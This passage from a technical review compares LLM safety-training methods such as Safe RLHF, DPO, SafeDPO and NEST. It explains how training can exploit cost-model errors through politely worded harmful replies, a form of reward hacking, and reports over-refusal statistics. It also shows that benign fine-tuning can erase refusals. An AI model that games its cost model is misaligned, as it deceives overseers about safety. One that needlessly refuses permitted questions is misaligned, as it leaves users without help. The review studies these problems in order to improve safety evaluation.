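NEST does better on all three measures, which makes its advantage more credible. The results for stock refusals conflict: Llama-Guard flagged less than half as many unsafe replies as it did for the uncensored model, but the StrongREJECT score rose slightly. Most of the uncensored model's unsafe replies apparently contained little that anyone could use, so training could remove many of them without preventing much practical harm. A developer who reports a fall in "unsafe replies" therefore also needs to report how dangerous those replies were.

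### How training exploits a cost model's errors

A cost model that is accurate on the replies that existed before training can be wrong about those that training produces. Suppose a model responds to a risky question with a careful answer 49 per cent of the time, a blunt harmful answer 50 per cent, and a politely worded harmful answer 1 per cent. The careful answer has a reward of 1, and each harmful answer has a reward of 2. The cost model correctly gives the blunt answer a cost of 2, but it gives the polite one a cost of −0.5, the same as it gives the careful answer.

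With λ = 2 and β = 1, the blunt answer falls to 2 per cent under the formula for the best policy, but the polite one rises from 1 to 5 per cent. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the polite harmful answer rises to 99.8 per cent. The measured average cost is then −0.5, which is within a limit of zero. Raising λ does not help, because the cost model gives the polite answer and the careful one the same cost. The model was right about 99 per cent of the original replies, but it is wrong about almost all of the new policy's replies.

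Real training follows the formula only roughly and may never find such a rare reply. The human checks in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* give mixed evidence on how often chatbots exploit the cost model's errors. On XSTest, the new cost model counted 18 more correct replies than experts did for the chatbot trained with it, and 12 more for the rival chatbot. The pattern was reversed on 1,000 other prompts. Among replies the cost model had rated safe, experts rejected 6 per cent of those from its own chatbot and 9 per cent of those from the rival. Exploitation was evidently not severe in that experiment, although the cost model still missed some unsafe replies.

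Choosing the best of several candidate replies can exploit errors in the reward and cost models in the same way. The paper proves a bound on the damage from these errors, and the bound grows with the number of candidates. The paper suggests picking a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always sending the top one. This reduces the influence of any single error, but it will sometimes send a reply that the cost model rightly scored as harmful.

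### Tests on prompts designed to elicit harm

*Suan* compares DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and a new method that gives the paper its name, all trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Its researchers first taught models from eight families to follow instructions, then trained them with these methods. They tested safety with four sets of harmful prompts and used other prompts to measure needless refusals and the quality of replies.

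On average, models trained with DPO or SafeDPO resisted harmful prompts well, while those trained with IPO were only slightly safer than before safety training. SafeDPO had no clear advantage over DPO, despite its additional safety margin. Both methods also made models refuse more harmless prompts and give worse replies, whereas IPO largely avoided these problems.

The new method came close to DPO on safety without those losses, according to the paper. One likely reason is that it soon stops training on pairs that the model already gets right. Suppose the reference model gives both replies in a pair the same probability, and training has made the safe one 148 times as likely as the other. The pair then keeps 38 per cent of its maximum influence under DPO with β = 0.1, but only 0.2 per cent under the new method.

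The method also penalises any large change in the probability of either recorded reply. In the earlier barking-dog example, DPO could not distinguish a chatbot that recommends talking to the neighbour from one that recommends fireworks. The new penalty is 1.27 for the first chatbot and 3.32 for the second, so training would favour the first.

The comparison favours the new method because the researchers tuned its settings but ran the other methods with their published defaults. The new method also has no explicit limit on harm.

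Results depend strongly on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train three models on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. After training, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 0.06 per cent of AdvBench prompts, Vicuna-7B to 7.56 per cent and Alpaca-7B to 66.32 per cent. Alpaca had written the replies in the training pairs, so training a model on its own replies did not ensure safety.

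The gap between constrained methods also looks smaller when people judge the replies than it does on some automatic scores. On the adversarial prompts in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the new chatbot gave nearly five times as many safe replies as the *Safe RLHF* chatbot, as scored by the new cost model. When experts judged replies to XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, they rated 191 of the new chatbot's replies safe, compared with 179 of the *Safe RLHF* chatbot's. The adversarial prompts may be harder, but without human judgements of those replies, the larger gap is weak evidence that the new chatbot is much safer.

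The trained models in these comparisons have at most 12 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. They are much weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026, and the results may not apply to those systems.

### Why later training can undo safety

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues which found that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. For example, if a model starts 99 per cent of its replies to a harmful request with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry", training that only swaps those two probabilities makes it refuse 99 times out of 100. But when a reply does start with "Sure", the model continues exactly as before.

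A change this narrow may be easy to reverse, even with harmless data. After training the three models with DPO, Zhang and colleagues trained them further on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that drew harmful replies, as judged by a language model. For the NEST rows, the training pairs came from the model's own replies, with those that were both safe and helpful marked as preferred.

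| Model | Training pairs | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Recorded | 0.06% | 75.40% |
| | NEST | 0.19% | 71.28% |
| Alpaca-7B | Recorded | 66.32% | 86.79% |
| | NEST | 58.05% | 84.35% |
| Vicuna-7B | Recorded | 7.56% | 48.53% |
| | NEST | 3.53% | 45.83% |

After further training, the share of Mistral's replies that were harmful rose from almost zero to three in four, so a safety test run beforehand would have been badly misleading. A company that trains a chatbot to stay within a harm limit and later teaches it about a new product needs to test it for harmful replies again.

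Zhang and colleagues argue that stock refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they have little connection to the meaning of the request. In one test, about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In another, a model learned to reproduce a fixed refusal almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps, about as quickly as it learned an unrelated sentence.

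The experiments fit this explanation but do not prove it, because replies that explain the harm also differ from stock refusals in length and variety. NEST lowered the final rate of harmful replies by only 2 to 4 percentage points with DPO. It helped more when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the safe replies directly. After further training, 60.61 per cent of that model's replies were harmful, compared with 79.83 per cent for the version trained on stock refusals.

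Another remedy is to train the model to recover after a reply has begun badly. Zhang and colleagues say that this reduces the loss of safety. When they added it to NEST on Llama-3-8B, further training raised the share of harmful replies by 16 points instead of 26. However, the share was higher with the remedy both before further training (63.75 per cent, compared with 35.07 per cent without it) and afterwards (79.46 per cent). The researchers suggest that harmful openings in the training text can themselves lead to harmful replies.

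Ordinary preference data can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that after DPO on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies, refusals of harmful prompts fell by 10.2 percentage points on BeaverTails and 15.5 points on XSTest. The losses were 7.7 and 11.7 points when the model had seen safety data near the end of its initial training. Researchers have also tried mixing safety examples into later training, or freezing the layers that best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues note that adding safety examples does not reliably prevent the loss.

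### How a refusal satisfies the limit

In the earlier example with three replies, the refusal had the lowest cost, −1, so a chatbot that always refuses would meet any limit down to −1. It would also get a perfect score on a test of only harmful prompts, which is why *DOG-DPO* (2026) checks that a lower rate of successful attacks does not come from refusing everything. The reward for helpfulness and the KL penalty discourage blanket refusal, but if most training prompts are dangerous, the chatbot gets little practice at recognising harmless ones.

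XSTest and OR-Bench both test for needless refusals. An XSTest-style prompt might ask how to kill the weeds in a driveway. *CompassDPO* (2026) uses OR-Bench's Hard-1K subset to count needless refusals of difficult but harmless prompts, and a separate toxic subset to count unsafe replies. Because the harmless prompts are chosen to be difficult, a chatbot that refuses half of them would refuse a far smaller share of everyday questions.

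Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. *DOG-DPO* uses only XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. *DPO Kernels* (2025) uses all 450 prompts and reports an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of harmful prompts refused. A chatbot that refused every prompt would be useless, but its F1 score of 0.62 would look only mediocre. Reporting needless refusals and harmful replies separately is clearer.

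Constrained training does not have to make a chatbot refuse most sensitive questions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that, by its experts' count, the *Safe RLHF* chatbot failed to answer 29 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts correctly (12 per cent), while the new chatbot failed on 25 (10 per cent). In the tests in *Suan*, SafeDPO and plain DPO both did worse than IPO on XSTest and OR-Bench, so SafeDPO's safety margin may not be the main cause of its worse results.

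Further safety training can increase needless refusals more than it improves safety when a model is already fairly safe. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding DPO to such a model raised safe replies from 96.00 to 97.04 per cent on BeaverTails and from 85.95 to 94.22 per cent on WildChat, but also raised needless refusals on XSTest from 8.16 to 19.33 per cent. The gain on WildChat might justify the extra refusals, but the gain on BeaverTails alone probably would not. With a different way of selecting the training pairs, every reply was safe, but the model needlessly refused 48 per cent of the time.

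Needless refusals do not always increase. In a test with a lower learning rate, *Similar Models Learn Differently* found that models with and without the early safety data each refused about half of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that NEST and stock refusals led to similar rates of needless refusal on XSTest.

### Whether a strict limit is worth the lost help

In their paper on high-confidence limits, Chittepu and colleagues argue that trading safety against helpfulness can lead to unacceptable replies in sensitive fields. With a simple trade-off, a large enough reward can outweigh any harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a stricter definition of harm, labeling as unsafe any information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose.

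Strict models leave harmless users without help. Nguyen and colleagues call a model that refuses every sensitive question "safe but useless", though sometimes it would not even be safe. For example, it would refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child, when the parent may be trying to prevent an accident. Chittepu and colleagues accept that models which put safety first can refuse too much, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* concedes that filters often block educational questions about poison or hacking.

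Much of this disagreement is about how bad the possible misuse is and how much the chatbot's answer would contribute to it. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a question would misuse the answer. Refusing them all turns away 999 others, so it reduces total harm only if the misuse would do more than 999 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That is very likely for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, but doubtful for a safe dose printed on the packet, since a refusal would hardly hinder anyone who wanted to misuse that information.

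This favours separate limits for different kinds of harm, with very strict ones for the most dangerous. A developer could also limit needless refusals, for example to 5 per cent of a fixed set of harmless prompts, and give that limit its own Lagrange multiplier. If no model could meet all the limits, the developer would have to decide openly which one to relax.

### Comparison with simpler methods

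A fixed penalty on cost is the easiest alternative to a multiplier, λ, that changes during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares the two using the same cost model. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many replies to adversarial prompts remained unsafe according to that cost model. When λ was fixed at 30, every reply met the cost limit, but helpfulness fell sharply. The fixed penalty was at least three times as strong, so this experiment shows the effect of a heavier penalty rather than a fixed one. In the *Safe RLHF* experiments described earlier, an adaptive λ beat every fixed weight.

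*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes plans to test its cost model and fixed penalty separately, since its comparison with the *Safe RLHF* chatbot combined the two.

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation is another simple alternative, since it uses the penalty only to choose among a frozen model's replies. When Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on the same starting model, GPT-4o-mini rated it below *Safe RLHF* but about equal to SafeDPO. The size of the penalty hardly affected those ratings, so the benefit may have come mostly from choosing replies with a high reward.

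None of the main comparisons in these two papers or in *Suan* includes a chatbot trained only on the safe replies in the shared dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained models to imitate safe replies and conclude that DPO makes models safer at first. However, they used different starting models for the two kinds of training, which may explain the difference. In the robot tests described earlier, imitating only safe episodes usually failed to keep the policy within its limit, but that is weak evidence about single replies.

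Those comparisons also lack a chatbot with an ordinary output filter, which blocks any reply that a classifier labels harmful. Published figures suggest that such a filter would reduce harmful replies almost as much as *Safe RLHF* did. The PKU-SafeRLHF classifier described earlier missed only 6 per cent of unsafe replies, though it also flagged some safe ones. The *Safe RLHF* starting model gave harmful replies to just over half of the evaluation prompts. If the classifier were equally accurate on that model's replies, about 3.2 per cent of the prompts would still draw a harmful reply, compared with 2.45 per cent after three rounds of *Safe RLHF* training.

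However, the filter would block more than half of all replies to those prompts, and users would see only a stock message in place of each one. A trained chatbot can instead give a safe and useful answer. But later training of the chatbot does not change the filter's weights, so the filter's protection might last better than Mistral's refusals did. The developer would still have to test the filter on the retrained chatbot's replies.
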